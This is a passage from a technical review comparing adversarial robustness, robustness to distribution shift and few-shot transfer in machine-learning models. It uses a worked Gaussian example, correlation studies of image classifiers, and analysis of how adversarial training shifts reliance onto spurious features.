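With $e=0.4$, A's ratio falls from 2 to 1.6 and its accuracy falls to 94.5%. B's sum has a mean of 30, but the opponent can lower it by 40, so B's ratio becomes $-1$ and its accuracy falls to 15.9%, far worse than guessing.

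Each classifier's accuracy falls to 50% when the attack size equals its signal per unit of attack, $w\cdot\mu/\lVert w\rVert_1$, which is 2 for A and 0.3 for B. B still scores higher against a very weak attack because its total signal is larger. At $e=0.05$, B scores 99.4% and A scores 97.4%. A takes the lead only when $e$ exceeds about 0.11.

A is the best possible linear classifier at $e=0.4$. Dobriban and colleagues prove that the best linear classifier against a per-feature attack gets each feature's weight by subtracting $e$ from the size of its mean, and ignores any feature whose mean is smaller than $e$. At $e=0.4$, only the strong feature gets any weight. At $e=0.1$, the best weights are 1.9 on the strong feature and 0.2 on each weak one, and the classifier with these weights scores 99.7% under attack.

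A's advantage also depends on the threat model. Limiting each feature's change to 0.4 lets the opponent move an input an $\ell_2$ distance of 4 against B, by changing 100 features, but only 0.4 against A, by changing one. If the rule instead limits the $\ell_2$ distance to $\varepsilon$, every linear classifier's ratio falls by $\varepsilon$, so B stays ahead at every $\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 4$, B scores 15.9% and A scores 2.3%.

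Dobriban and colleagues show that the best ordinary classifier is also the best against an $\ell_2$ attack when the classes are equally common and every feature has equal noise, as in this example. Kumano (2026) reports in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* that this need not hold when some features are noisier than others. With independent features, the best ordinary classifier weights each feature by its mean divided by its variance. The best robust classifier adds the same constant to every variance before dividing, so it relies less on low-noise features with small means.

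### Accuracy under distribution shift

Suppose the strong feature's mean falls from 2 to 0.5 in a new source of data, perhaps because the animals there have fainter stripes. A's accuracy drops to $\Phi(0.5)=69.1\%$, while B's stays at 99.9%. If the weak features' means halve to 0.15 instead, perhaps because a cheaper lens blurs the fur, B drops to $\Phi(1.5)=93.3\%$ and A stays at 97.7%.

Both shifts move the centre of each class by the same distance. The first changes one mean by 1.5, and the second changes 100 means by 0.15 each, for a distance of $\sqrt{100}\times0.15=1.5$. We therefore can't predict from the size of a shift which classifier will do better. That depends on how much of each classifier's signal remains in the new data.

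In this example, accuracy on the line should fail when a shift points along the weights of one classifier, as each of the two shifts above does exactly. An opponent could choose such a direction on purpose, or a cheaper lens could produce one by accident. If every mean instead shrinks by the same factor, both ratios shrink by that factor, so the classifiers stay on a common line and keep their order. A shift in a random direction would also matter little, as in the Gaussian model of Miller and colleagues. A random shift of length 1.5 typically changes A's ratio by only about 0.15.

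A feature's resistance to attack and its stability across sources are separate properties. A is the better classifier under attack at $e=0.4$, but it fails badly if the strong feature is the one that changes. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) studies a regression model in which training against attacks increases reliance on spurious features. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) finds that in a related Gaussian model, such training can help or harm accuracy under shift, depending partly on how well each feature separates the classes.

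### Learning a new task

In the few-shot test, each learner keeps its own set of features but chooses new weights. In the new task, the strong feature has mean $y$ and each weak feature has mean $0.2y$. To set its weights, each learner multiplies every example by its label and averages the results. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) analyses this rule.

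A has a single weight to learn, and only its sign affects the answers. After $n$ examples the weight is Gaussian with mean 1 and variance $1/n$, so the sign is right with probability $\Phi(\sqrt n)$. With the right sign A's accuracy is $\Phi(1)=84.1\%$, and with the wrong sign it is 15.9%. Its expected accuracy is

$$\Phi(\sqrt n)\,\Phi(1)+\big(1-\Phi(\sqrt n)\big)\big(1-\Phi(1)\big),$$

which is 83% with five examples and 84% with ten.

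B has $d=100$ weights to learn. Let $v$ be the list of true means, so $\lVert v\rVert^2=100\times0.2^2=4$. The learned weights $\hat w$ equal $v$ plus noise of variance $1/n$ in each feature, and their accuracy is $\Phi(\hat w\cdot v/\lVert\hat w\rVert)$. Two approximations simplify this:

1. The noise partly cancels when $\hat w$ is multiplied by $v$, so $\hat w\cdot v\approx\lVert v\rVert^2$.
2. The noise does not cancel in the length of $\hat w$. The $d-1$ directions perpendicular to $v$ each add about $1/n$ to the squared length, so $\lVert\hat w\rVert^2\approx\lVert v\rVert^2+(d-1)/n$.

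Together they give

$$\mathrm{acc}_n\approx\Phi\!\left(\frac{\lVert v\rVert^2}{\sqrt{\lVert v\rVert^2+(d-1)/n}}\right).$$

With five examples, the ratio is $4/\sqrt{4+19.8}=0.82$ and B's accuracy is about 79%. With ten, the ratio is $4/\sqrt{4+9.9}=1.07$ and the accuracy is about 86%. The approximation ignores noise along $v$, so it overstates accuracy by about half a percentage point or less. The formula would not work for A, because with $d=1$ it leaves out the risk of a wrong sign.

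A is more accurate up to the eighth example and B from the ninth onwards. By then A is close to its maximum accuracy, while B's accuracy keeps rising towards 97.7%. Which classifier does better depends on the number of examples relative to the number of features. B has more signal in total, but it must estimate 100 weights before it can use that signal well.

Useless features make this worse. Suppose B also had to learn weights for 10,000 features that contained only noise. With unlimited examples it would learn to ignore them and still reach 97.7%, but with five examples it would score about 54%. *High-dimensional classification using features annealed independence rules* (2008) proves that noise can build up in this way until a classifier is no better than random guessing, even when the classes are perfectly separable.

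The same two influences appear in a more general theory. *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti, 2026) bounds the error of classifiers that use features from a frozen network to compare an input with the average of each class. The bound has one term for variation along the line between the class centres, and further terms for errors in estimating those centres, which shrink as examples are added.

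The variance along that line, divided by the squared distance between the centres, is 0.25 for A's feature and 0.06 for B's. This is why B does better in the end. But if we count variance in every direction and add the two classes together, the ratio is 0.5 for A and 12.5 for B, so B needs more examples. A formula quoted in *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex* predicts few-shot error from similar quantities, including the distance between the centres and the number of directions in which each class varies.

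Robust learning needs more examples here too. With unlimited examples of the new task, a per-feature attack of size 0.1 would lower B's accuracy from 97.7% to 84.1%. When B has learned from five examples, the same attack lowers its accuracy from 79% to about 51%. A has one weight to learn, and after five examples the attack lowers its accuracy only from 83% to 81%.

Schmidt and colleagues prove that every learning algorithm needs these extra examples in their version of the Gaussian model. Kumano finds a similar gap for transformers that learn from examples in a prompt. One example can bring ordinary accuracy within a fixed distance of its best possible value, but it takes a number of examples proportional to $\sqrt d$ to bring robust accuracy equally close to its own best value.

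### Independent in principle

The table collects the scores for the two classifiers, or for the two learners in the few-shot rows.

| Test | A: one strong feature | B: 100 weak features |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | 97.7% | 99.9% |
| Attack of size 0.4 on each feature | 94.5% | 15.9% |
| Strong feature's mean falls to 0.5 | 69.1% | 99.9% |
| Weak features' means halve | 97.7% | 93.3% |
| New task, 5 examples | 83% | 79% |
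| New task, 10 examples | 84% | 86% |

An attack of size 0.05 favours B, and one of size 0.4 favours A. We can combine either attack with either shift and with five or ten examples of the new task. All eight combinations of winners are therefore possible, so the winners on any two axes don't determine the winner on the third.

This example shows that the axes are independent in the weakest of the three senses, which is that a classifier can score high on one axis and low on another. The comparison also depends heavily on the details of each test, since A is more robust than B to one of the distribution shifts in the table but not to the other.

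### What training would produce

The example proves that the scores can differ, but it doesn't show that they do in trained networks. Ordinary training on these data would probably produce neither A nor B, since each ignores useful features. The most accurate classifier, which we call C, uses all 101 features and weights each by its mean.

C has an ordinary accuracy of 99.98%. It scores 99.7% when the strong feature's mean falls and 99.1% when the weak means halve. A learner with all 101 features scores about 84% on the few-shot test with five examples and 90% with ten. C does well on both shifts and on the new task, and its only serious weakness is the attack, which lowers its accuracy to 52.2% at $e=0.4$. If trained models differed mainly in how well they approximated C, their scores under shift and in few-shot transfer could rise and fall together, even though the axes are independent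 in principle.

Which solution a network reaches depends on how it is trained. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) proves that, for a two-layer network on data with robust and non-robust features, standard training leads to a non-robust solution and adversarial training guides the network towards a robust one. This is stronger than showing that both solutions exist, but it covers only a small network and idealised data.

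Kumano also tested trained six-layer transformers, which learned to tell apart image classes absent from their pre-training by using unaltered examples in the prompt. On Caltech-256 images, a transformer with standard pre-training averaged 78.0% accuracy on unaltered images and 23.8% under attack. One with adversarial pre-training averaged 74.6% and 62.4%. Their few-shot accuracy was fairly similar but their robustness was very different, so at least these two scores can differ in trained networks too.

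## Do models that score well on one axis score well on the others?

The two-classifier example shows that the scores can differ. To find out how often they do, researchers run the same real models through several tests and correlate the results. The published correlations range from about zero to 0.9. Much of that spread comes from differences in how studies express their scores, which models they include and how strong their attacks are.

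### Distribution shift and few-shot transfer

Djolonga and colleagues tested 39 image models on 23 measures of accuracy, most of them under distribution shift, and on the 19 transfer tasks of VTAB-1k. The models came from 12 groups that differed in architecture, training method and pre-training data. Across the models, accuracy under shift and transfer performance had a correlation of 0.73, which fell to 0.12 after adjusting for ImageNet accuracy.

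If the 39 models were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 0.54 to 0.85 for the first correlation and −0.20 to 0.42 for the second. The true uncertainty is larger, because models from the same group resemble each other. ImageNet accuracy therefore seems to account for most of the link between the two axes, but a modest link beyond it is still possible.

Results also differ between tasks, which the averages don't show. No measure of accuracy under shift predicted transfer well to VTAB's medical and satellite images or to its tasks about scene structure. For the scene tasks, plain ImageNet accuracy was the best predictor. Some groups of models had reasonable scores on ImageNet and under shift but transferred less well. Djolonga and colleagues mention one design choice that matters here. Networks that use batch normalisation, a common way of rescaling the signals inside a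 network, do worse in transfer than those that use group normalisation.

To test how much information each measure adds to ImageNet accuracy, they also trained a simple classifier to guess which of the 12 groups a model belonged to, first from ImageNet accuracy alone and then with one or two other scores. Most of the other scores improved the guesses only slightly. Scores on video frames or newly collected photographs helped most, and scores on altered copies of ImageNet images helped less.

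This is good evidence about transfer with 1,000 examples per task, but weaker evidence about learning from five examples, where models could rank differently.

### Factor analysis of fine-tuned networks

Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022) added adversarial attacks to the comparison in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*. They fine-tuned nine ImageNet-pretrained networks on 36 datasets with various settings, which produced more than 31,000 networks. Some were trained on a full training set, others on 100 or 10 examples per class. They then tested each network on its own dataset and on others with the same labels, for a total of 172 dataset pairs.

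They recorded six scores on each test set:

- ordinary error
- error under a weaker and a stronger attack (two scores)
- log-likelihood, which is high when a network gives the correct label a high probability
- calibration error, the mismatch between a network's confidence and how often it is right
- demographic disparity, which here measures how much predictions differ between two groups of images that an algorithm picks out

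With the two attacks on corrupted images left out, each network had 16 scores: six on ID data, four on corrupted ID data and six averaged over OOD datasets.

Factor analysis looks for a few hidden quantities that could account for the correlations among many scores. Suppose a school has exam marks in algebra, geometry, French and Spanish. If pupils who do well in algebra also do well in geometry, and likewise for the two languages, two factors may describe the marks nearly as well as four subjects do. In symbols, the method first rescales every score to have mean 0 and variance 1, then approximates score $c_i$ as

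$$c_i\approx\lambda_{i1}f_1+\lambda_{i2}f_2+\dots+\lambda_{ik}f_k.$$

The $f$s are the factors, which the method makes uncorrelated with one another. The loading $\lambda_{ij}$ runs from −1 to 1 and measures how strongly score $i$ depends on factor $j$. If two scores have loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 on one factor and none on any other, their correlation under the model is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

The analyst has to decide how many factors to keep. A common rule is to keep those that account for at least as much variance as one original score, which gave four here. The analyst also chooses among mathematically equivalent "rotations" of the factors, usually one that is easy to interpret. Wenzel and colleagues say other standard rotations gave similar results.

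| Factor | Scores that depend on it |
|---|---|
| 1 | ordinary error, error under attack and log-likelihood, including on corrupted images |
| 2 | almost every OOD score, and no others |
| 3 | mainly calibration error |
| 4 | mainly demographic disparity |

Ordinary and adversarial error therefore share a factor. OOD error also depends heavily on this factor, so a network's ordinary error can still be used to predict a good deal about its error on a new source. But OOD scores also share a second factor of their own, which makes them vary together in a way that ordinary error does not capture.

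Two features of the study make it unsafe to conclude that adversarial robustness is just an aspect of ordinary accuracy. First, the attacks were tiny. Their $\ell_2$ budgets were 0.001 and 0.02, whereas the usual budget for CIFAR-10, which has much smaller images, is 0.5. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.02 spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image moves each value by about 0.013 of one step on the 0–255 scale. An attack this weak will mostly change the network's predictions on images it was already close to getting wrong, so error under attack stays close to ordinary error. Second, none of the nine networks had been adversarially trained, so the sample had little variation in robustness for a separate factor to describe.

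The second problem is that the factor analysis pools networks fine-tuned on different datasets. One of the nine, DeiT, averaged 1.4% error on synthetic images of car interiors and 92.5% on RxRx1. When nearly every network fails on a dataset, ordinary and adversarial error are both high, whatever the differences between networks. Part of the first factor may therefore reflect how hard the datasets are.

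The factor analysis also left out the networks trained on 100 or 10 examples per class, so it has no bearing on few-shot transfer.

### Four patterns and the best predictor

In the rest of the study, Wenzel and colleagues avoided the pooling problem by plotting OOD against ID accuracy separately for each of the 172 dataset pairs. They found four typical patterns, and which one appeared depended mostly on the task.

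| Pattern | Interpretation | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Rising line | higher ID accuracy goes with higher OOD accuracy | household objects in four visual styles, satellite images |
| Vertical line | nearly equal ID accuracy, very different OOD accuracy | car interiors, tissue slides from Camelyon17 |
| Horizontal line near zero | every model fails on the new source | some pairs of camera-trap locations |
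| Shapeless cloud | ID accuracy says little about OOD accuracy | other pairs of camera-trap locations |

Accuracy on the line is the first of these patterns. The study found no negative correlations between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy, though Teney and colleagues later found some by including models that such comparisons usually discard.

Wenzel and colleagues computed the rank correlation between each candidate predictor and OOD error within each dataset pair, then averaged over pairs so that every task counted equally. Among predictors that need only ID data, ID error had the highest average correlation, at 0.49. Error on corrupted ID images was close behind at 0.44, but its correlation fell to 0.01 after they adjusted OOD error for ID error.

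Adversarial error did no better. It correlated positively with OOD error, but ID error accounted for essentially all of the correlation. This result was likely from the start, because the attacks were so small that adversarial error nearly matched ID error and could add little information. The result for corrupted images is more informative because corruptions change a model's accuracy substantially.

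Error on another out-of-distribution (OOD) dataset was a better predictor than any score from in-distribution (ID) data, and it added information beyond ID error. Anyone choosing between models for a new hospital would therefore learn more from testing them at a second hospital than from running adversarial attacks on them or adding noise to the original slides.

The best training procedure depended partly on the size of the training set. With full datasets, fine-tuning the whole network was better on most tasks. With 10 examples per class, training only the last layer was better on 40% of tasks, and it helped most on OOD data. But Wenzel and colleagues treat a small training set as an experimental condition and do not report how well a network's few-shot accuracy predicts its other scores.

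### Adversarial robustness in 326 models

Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, used a much stronger attack and a wider range of models. They scored 326 ImageNet classifiers on nine "quality dimensions": accuracy; robustness to attacks, to corruptions and to OOD images; calibration; balance between classes; reliance on the object instead of its background; reliance on shape instead of texture; and number of weights.

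The OOD robustness score is a model's accuracy on each of five collections of sketches, silhouettes and other unusual images, divided by its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs and averaged across the five. The adversarial robustness score is calculated the same way from accuracy under FGSM and under ten steps of PGD, with a pixel budget of 8/255.

Across all 326 models, adversarial robustness had no significant rank correlation with robustness to corruptions (p = 0.84) or to OOD images (p = 0.15). These p-values correspond to correlations of roughly 0.01 and 0.08 in magnitude. With this many models, a correlation of about 0.11 would have been significant, so the results show almost no relation and can't be explained by too small a sample.

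Yet the study also found that most of the nine dimensions improve together. More accurate models tended to be more robust to attacks and to OOD images, and to rely less on backgrounds. The two findings are compatible because accuracy can be moderately correlated with each of two scores that are unrelated to each other.

Correlations can't show the effect of changing a model's training method, so Hesse and colleagues also compared matched groups. Each row of the table compares models trained with a standard method to models with similar or identical architectures trained with a different method. The scores are group averages, and the AutoAttack column comes from a separate check using AutoAttack, a stronger suite of attacks.

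| Change | Models per group | Accuracy | Adversarial robustness | AutoAttack | OOD robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 11 | 0.82 → 0.74 | 0.12 → 0.52 | 0.04 → 0.68 | 0.60 → 0.63 |
| Vision-language training | 24 | 0.81 → 0.74 | 0.18 → 0.10 | 0.09 → 0.01 | 0.56 → 1.00 |
| Pre-training without labels, then full fine-tuning | 25 | 0.81 → 0.84 | 0.16 → 0.24 | 0.07 → 0.07 | 0.58 → 0.73 |
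| Larger labelled dataset (transformers only) | 16 | 0.81 → 0.84 | 0.21 → 0.17 | 0.09 → 0.05 | 0.61 → 0.69 |
| A1, a long training recipe with heavy augmentation | 19 | 0.79 → 0.80 | 0.12 → 0.47 | 0.03 → 0.05 | 0.52 → 0.31 |

Adversarial training more than quadrupled adversarial robustness but lowered accuracy by eight points. OOD robustness rose only from 0.60 to 0.63, which was not significant even at Hesse and colleagues' loosest threshold of p < 0.2, so their conclusion that adversarial training also improves OOD robustness seems too strong.

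By contrast, vision-language models, which learn from captioned images as CLIP does, had far higher OOD robustness and somewhat lower adversarial robustness. Their OOD score of 1.00 means they did about as well on the unusual images as on ordinary photographs.

The models in this comparison differ in several ways. The vision-language models had more weights and much more training data, and they classified without fine-tuning, while the standard models were trained on ImageNet's labels. The vision-language models' training data also probably contained sketches and similar images. That can't be the whole explanation, because they also beat other models with similarly large training sets. The best vision-language model reached 0.87 raw accuracy on the OOD images, compared with 0.79 for the best other model, and 14 of the top 15 models were vision-language models.

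### Raw and relative scores

The studies seem to disagree partly because they express scores differently. Wenzel and colleagues use raw error rates, which vary with a model's general quality. Hesse and colleagues divide scores by accuracy on unaltered images, which removes part of that shared influence and should usually weaken the correlations.

Multiplying in-distribution accuracy by the relative score gives raw OOD accuracy, but only approximately, because both figures are group averages. For adversarial training, this gives about 0.82 × 0.60 = 0.49 before and 0.74 × 0.63 = 0.47 after, so the small relative gain becomes a small loss in raw accuracy. For vision-language models, it gives about 0.45 before and 0.74 after, so they improve on both scores.

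Taori and colleagues saw the same reversal in adversarially trained models on video frames, where effective robustness was positive but accuracy fell. Both kinds of score are useful, but comparing a raw correlation from one study with an adjusted one from another is misleading.

### The choice of models

A correlation also depends on which models are in the sample, especially when it involves adversarial robustness. If four ordinary models have accuracies of 70%, 75%, 80% and 85% and robust accuracies of 1%, 2%, 3% and 4%, the correlation is 1. Adding two adversarially trained models, with accuracies of 72% and 76% and robust accuracies of 50% and 55%, lowers Pearson's coefficient to −0.28. Spearman's falls only to 0.37, because it uses ranks and so isn't affected by the size of the gap between 4% and 50%.

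This could explain why Hesse and colleagues report a positive rank correlation between accuracy and adversarial robustness, even though adversarial training lowers accuracy. Few of their models are adversarially trained, so the correlation mostly reflects how ordinary models rank against each other, and nearly all of those do badly under a strong attack.

Hesse and colleagues also show that the correlations depend on which models are sampled. An earlier study by Liu and colleagues had found that adversarial robustness correlates with robustness to corruptions and to OOD images. When Hesse and colleagues restricted their data to a similar set of models, they found correlations of 0.65 and 0.69. Across all 326 models, with the same tests and definitions, both correlations were close to zero.

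The near-zero result comes from pooling models with opposite trends, which largely cancel. Adversarial robustness was positively correlated with the other two kinds of robustness among transformers, but negatively correlated among convolutional networks. The negative correlations appeared only in convolutional networks trained on the standard ImageNet set, not in those trained on the larger version. The near-zero figure is therefore a fair description of this collection but a poor guide to any one family of models.

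### The strength of the attack

A stronger attack can reverse the order of two models, as it did for the classifiers in the worked example. Studies that use attacks of different strengths can also rank models differently. Adversarial error follows ordinary error at the tiny perturbation budgets used by Wenzel and colleagues, but the order of models can be quite different at a budget of 8/255.

The attack method matters too, as the last row of the table shows. Under FGSM and PGD, the A1 recipe seems to make models almost as robust as adversarial training does. Under AutoAttack, A1 raises robustness only from 0.03 to 0.05, whereas adversarially trained models reach 0.68. Those models score lower, at 0.52, under the weaker attacks, so the AutoAttack test presumably used a smaller perturbation budget. A1 probably makes these networks harder for simple gradient attacks to fool without making them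 much more robust.

Misleading scores like these may also have affected the correlations. A1 and two shorter versions of the recipe account for up to 57 of the 326 models. These models have high measured adversarial robustness but low robustness to OOD images, and their robustness to corruptions falls surprisingly steeply, from 0.50 to 0.06 for A1. At least some are ResNets, so they may contribute to the negative correlations among convolutional models. Recomputing the correlations without them would be a simple check.

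Hesse and colleagues repeated their correlation analysis with AutoAttack, and their statistically significant conclusions held. But the AutoAttack scores had a rank correlation of only 0.64 with the original adversarial robustness scores. With the top and bottom tenth of models excluded, AutoAttack reduced the average score from 0.20 to 0.04 and the standard deviation from 0.11 to 0.03. Among ordinary models, a rank correlation based on AutoAttack therefore mostly compares scores near zero, where a small difference can change a model's rank a lot.

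### Learning from hostile examples

For language models, one study tests few-shot learning and resistance to an opponent together. Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, gave 21 models four or eight labelled examples in a prompt and asked them to classify a new text. One task was to separate safe from unsafe text, and the other was to judge whether a text was positive or negative. The opponent leaves the new text alone but flips the labels of a fraction $\alpha$ of the examples. A model's safe radius is

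$$\alpha_{\max}=\max\{\alpha:\mathrm{acc}(\alpha)\ge 70\%\},$$

the largest fraction of flipped labels at which it still gets at least 70% of answers right.

Accuracy with correct labels and safe radius had a correlation of 0.90 across the 21 models, but part of that correlation comes from the 70% threshold. It therefore overstates how closely few-shot ability and robustness go together. A model that scores below 70% with correct labels has a safe radius near zero however it responds to flipped labels, and a model that scores 71% can lose only one point before falling below the threshold. The paper lists ten models above the threshold in its comparison across families, and the correlation among these works out at about 0.77, which is still strong but also inflated by the threshold.

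Models with nearly equal accuracy can also differ in safe radius. With four examples, Pythia 1.4B was 96% accurate and had a radius of 0.31, while Qwen2.5 7B was 98% accurate and had a radius of 0.57. Despite the paper's title, model size did not reliably predict safe radius, since the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model had a larger radius than the 7-billion-parameter one with both four and eight examples.

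Interpreting a large safe radius is a harder problem. The highest reported value is 0.60, although the paper gives the tested range as 0 to 0.5. If 60% of the labels are wrong, a model that learned the task purely from the examples should tend to give the wrong answer. At that level, a model can keep answering correctly, and so count as robust, only by ignoring the examples and relying on what it learned in pre-training.

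Zhang and colleagues recognise this in the sentiment task, where the smallest Qwen model also reached 0.60. Its accuracy fell 18 times less per flipped label there than in the safety task, and they call this "pseudo-robustness". The safety task separates the two abilities better, but these models may well have known something about unsafe text before they saw any examples. A task with invented categories would separate the abilities more clearly.

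The paper's theory does not settle the matter. For a simplified transformer that learns linear tasks, Zhang and colleagues derive a bound on the worst-case error when the distribution of tasks can move a distance $\rho$:

$$\text{worst-case error}\le\text{ordinary error}+C_1\rho\sqrt{\frac dm}+C_2\frac{\rho^2}{\sqrt N}+\text{a term of order }\frac1N.$$

Here $d$ is the number of input features, $m$ is the width of an attention head (a component that combines information from different parts of the prompt), $N$ is the number of examples, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ don't depend on $\rho$, $m$ or $N$. The bound shrinks as heads get wider or the number of examples grows. However, flipping labels is a different kind of change, and the experiment only partly supports the prediction about examples. Going from four examples to eight raised the safe radius for the two smallest Qwen models, barely changed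 it for the third, and lowered it from 0.57 to 0.47 for the largest.

None of the 21 models has more than 7 billion parameters, so the study is weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026. It mainly suggests that a model needs some few-shot ability to do well on this test.

### The case for a single factor

Perhaps all these scores mostly measure one thing, the general quality of a model. In the notation of factor analysis, each score would be

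$$s_j=\lambda_j g+u_j,$$

where $g$ is general quality, every loading $\lambda_j$ is positive, and the leftover parts $u_j$ have nothing to do with one another.

There is good reason to think that models that score well on one axis also score well on others. Wenzel and colleagues report the average ID and OOD error of their nine architectures over all tasks. In none of the 36 possible pairs does the architecture with the lower ID error have the higher OOD error. DeiT is best on both, at 10.1% and 36.4%, and DenseNet is worst on both, at 14.5% and 44.3%.

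Scale also seems to improve many scores at once. When Djolonga and colleagues increased the pre-training data from 1 million images to 13 million and trained ten times longer, classification errors under shift fell by a relative 20–30%. Switching to a larger network cut them by a further 5–20%. Earlier work had found that scale also improves transfer.

Low adjusted correlations also don't count against a single factor. If $g$ is the only thing two scores share, and ID accuracy is a good measure of $g$, then accounting for ID accuracy should leave a correlation of about zero. The correlations of 0.12 reported by Djolonga and colleagues and 0.01 reported by Wenzel and colleagues are what this view predicts. They show that one score adds little to ID accuracy as a predictor of the other, not that the axes are independent, although people sometimes cite such figures as proof of independence.

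A correlation of 0.73 means that a linear fit on one score accounts for 0.73² = 53% of the variation in the other. The remaining 47% comes from factors specific to each test, including noise. Even if general quality is the largest single influence on both scores, many pairs of models could still rank in opposite orders on the two tests.

On individual tasks, it is easy to find pairs of models where the one with the higher in-distribution (ID) error has the lower out-of-distribution (OOD) error, but averaging over ten tasks hides them. For example, models were fine-tuned on one style of image from PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and tested on the other styles. gMLP had a higher ID error than DenseNet (7.0% against 6.1%) but a much lower OOD error (43.4% against 52.3%).

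A single factor, $g$, explains the scores least well when developers change the training method. If every score rises with $g$ and nothing else connects them, a better training method should raise all of them. Adversarial training greatly raised adversarial robustness but lowered accuracy. Vision-language training raised OOD robustness but lowered accuracy and adversarial robustness. Even a larger labelled dataset, a straightforward way to improve models overall, raised transformers' accuracy and OOD robustness but lowered their adversarial robustness, including when measured with AutoAttack.

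These comparisons are limited as evidence about models in general, because adversarially trained models are specialised and rare, and vision-language models have already seen images like those in the OOD tests. But scores can also separate when the same model is tested at a different image resolution. When Djolonga and colleagues adjusted the resolution and briefly fine-tuned models to match, they often found large gains on ObjectNet and on a set of photographs chosen because an earlier network had misclassified them, but only marginal gains on ImageNet.

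A single factor summarises ordinary image classifiers reasonably well when they differ mainly in quality, at least for accuracy on in-distribution and out-of-distribution data. It summarises models trained with different methods poorly, and does worse when they are tested with strong adversarial attacks.

None of these studies scored the same models on all three axes, which is the largest gap in the evidence. Djolonga and colleagues did not run attacks, and Hesse and colleagues used only tests that need no fine-tuning, which rules out most few-shot tests. The relation between adversarial robustness and ordinary few-shot transfer is therefore the least studied of the three, and the other two relations hardly constrain it. For example, if accuracy under shift had a correlation of 0.73 with transfer and 0.08 with adversarial robustness in one set of models, the correlation between transfer and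 adversarial robustness could be anything from −0.62 to 0.74.

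## What training for one axis does to the others

Researchers change one part of training, keep the rest the same as far as they can, and measure the effect, because it can't be inferred from correlations between existing models. Much of this work concerns adversarial training, which targets adversarial robustness but also affects performance under distribution shift and few-shot transfer.

### Adversarial training and distribution shift

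Adversarial training can increase a model's reliance on spurious features. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, by Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, explains why with a regression model that predicts a number $Y$ from a list of Gaussian features $X$:

$$Y=\langle X,\theta^{\mathrm{opt}}\rangle+W.$$

Here $W$ is Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma_w^2$, and the true weights $\theta^{\mathrm{opt}}$ are zero for every spurious feature. The spurious features are correlated with the core ones but add no information once the core features are known. With enough data, ordinary training finds $\theta^{\mathrm{opt}}$, so the trained model does not use the spurious features.

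Now let an opponent change $X$ by any $\delta$ with $\lVert\delta\rVert_p\le\varepsilon$. The expected squared error under attack follows in three steps:

1. A change $\delta$ moves the prediction by $\langle\delta,\theta\rangle$, which can be at most $\varepsilon\lVert\theta\rVert_q$, where $1/p+1/q=1$.
2. The opponent always moves the prediction away from $Y$, so the squared error becomes $(|Y-\langle X,\theta\rangle|+\varepsilon\lVert\theta\rVert_q)^2$.
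3. Before the attack, the error is Gaussian with variance $\sigma_\theta^2=(\theta-\theta^{\mathrm{opt}})^\top\Sigma(\theta-\theta^{\mathrm{opt}})+\sigma_w^2$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the features. Its average absolute size is $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,\sigma_\theta$.

Expanding the square and averaging gives

$$L_{p,\varepsilon}(\theta)=\sigma_\theta^2+2\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\varepsilon\lVert\theta\rVert_q\,\sigma_\theta+\varepsilon^2\lVert\theta\rVert_q^2.$$

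The first term is the ordinary loss. The other two grow with $\lVert\theta\rVert_q$, so adversarial training favours weights that make this norm small. The opponent's budget determines the norm, which is the largest absolute value of any weight for an $\ell_1$ budget, the $\ell_2$ norm for an $\ell_2$ budget, and the sum of the weights' absolute values for an $\ell_\infty$ budget.

Suppose a core feature has variance 1 and a true weight of 1, and three spurious features copy it exactly in the training data. A model can put all its weight on the core feature or a quarter on each of the four features. Its predictions on unaltered data are the same either way, but the norms of the weights differ.

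| Weights | Norm for an $\ell_1$ budget | Norm for an $\ell_2$ budget | Norm for an $\ell_\infty$ budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on the core feature | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 on each of four features | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |

With $\sigma_w^2=0.01$ and an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.2, spreading the weight across more features lowers the loss under attack from 0.082 to 0.036. An opponent with an $\ell_1$ or $\ell_2$ budget has to divide it among all the features the model uses, so using more of them weakens the attack. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the opponent can change every feature by $\varepsilon$ at once, so spreading the weight does not help.

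If the three copies become independent of the core feature in a new source but keep their variance of 1, the spread-out model's squared error rises from 0.01 to 0.76. The model that uses only the core feature still has an error of 0.01.

Training against $\ell_\infty$ attacks can also push a model towards spurious features if their values are on a larger scale than those of the core features. If a spurious feature is a copy of the core feature with values three times as large, a weight of one third on the copy gives the same predictions as a weight of 1 on the core feature, and the attack changes the model's output a third as much. In simulations with two core and three spurious features, Moayeri and colleagues found that reliance on the spurious features grew with the budget for $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ attacks, but for $\ell_\infty$ attacks only after they had scaled those features up.

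### Tests on twenty trained models

Moayeri and colleagues tested whether image models behave the same way, using 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks. These were ResNet-18s and ResNet-50s, with each architecture trained at five $\ell_2$ and five $\ell_\infty$ budgets. The table compares them with ordinary versions of both architectures on five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What it measures | Trained against $\ell_2$ attacks | Trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks |
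|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9 | accuracy lost when an object's new background comes from a random class instead of its own | 9 of 10 lost more | 5 of 10 lost more |
| Waterbirds | accuracy lost when land birds appear over water and water birds over land | 10 of 10 lost more | 6 of 10 lost more |
| RIVAL10 | how much noise on the object matters, compared with noise on the background | object mattered less | object mattered less |
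| Salient ImageNet-1M | the same for core and spurious regions | core regions mattered less | no such effect |
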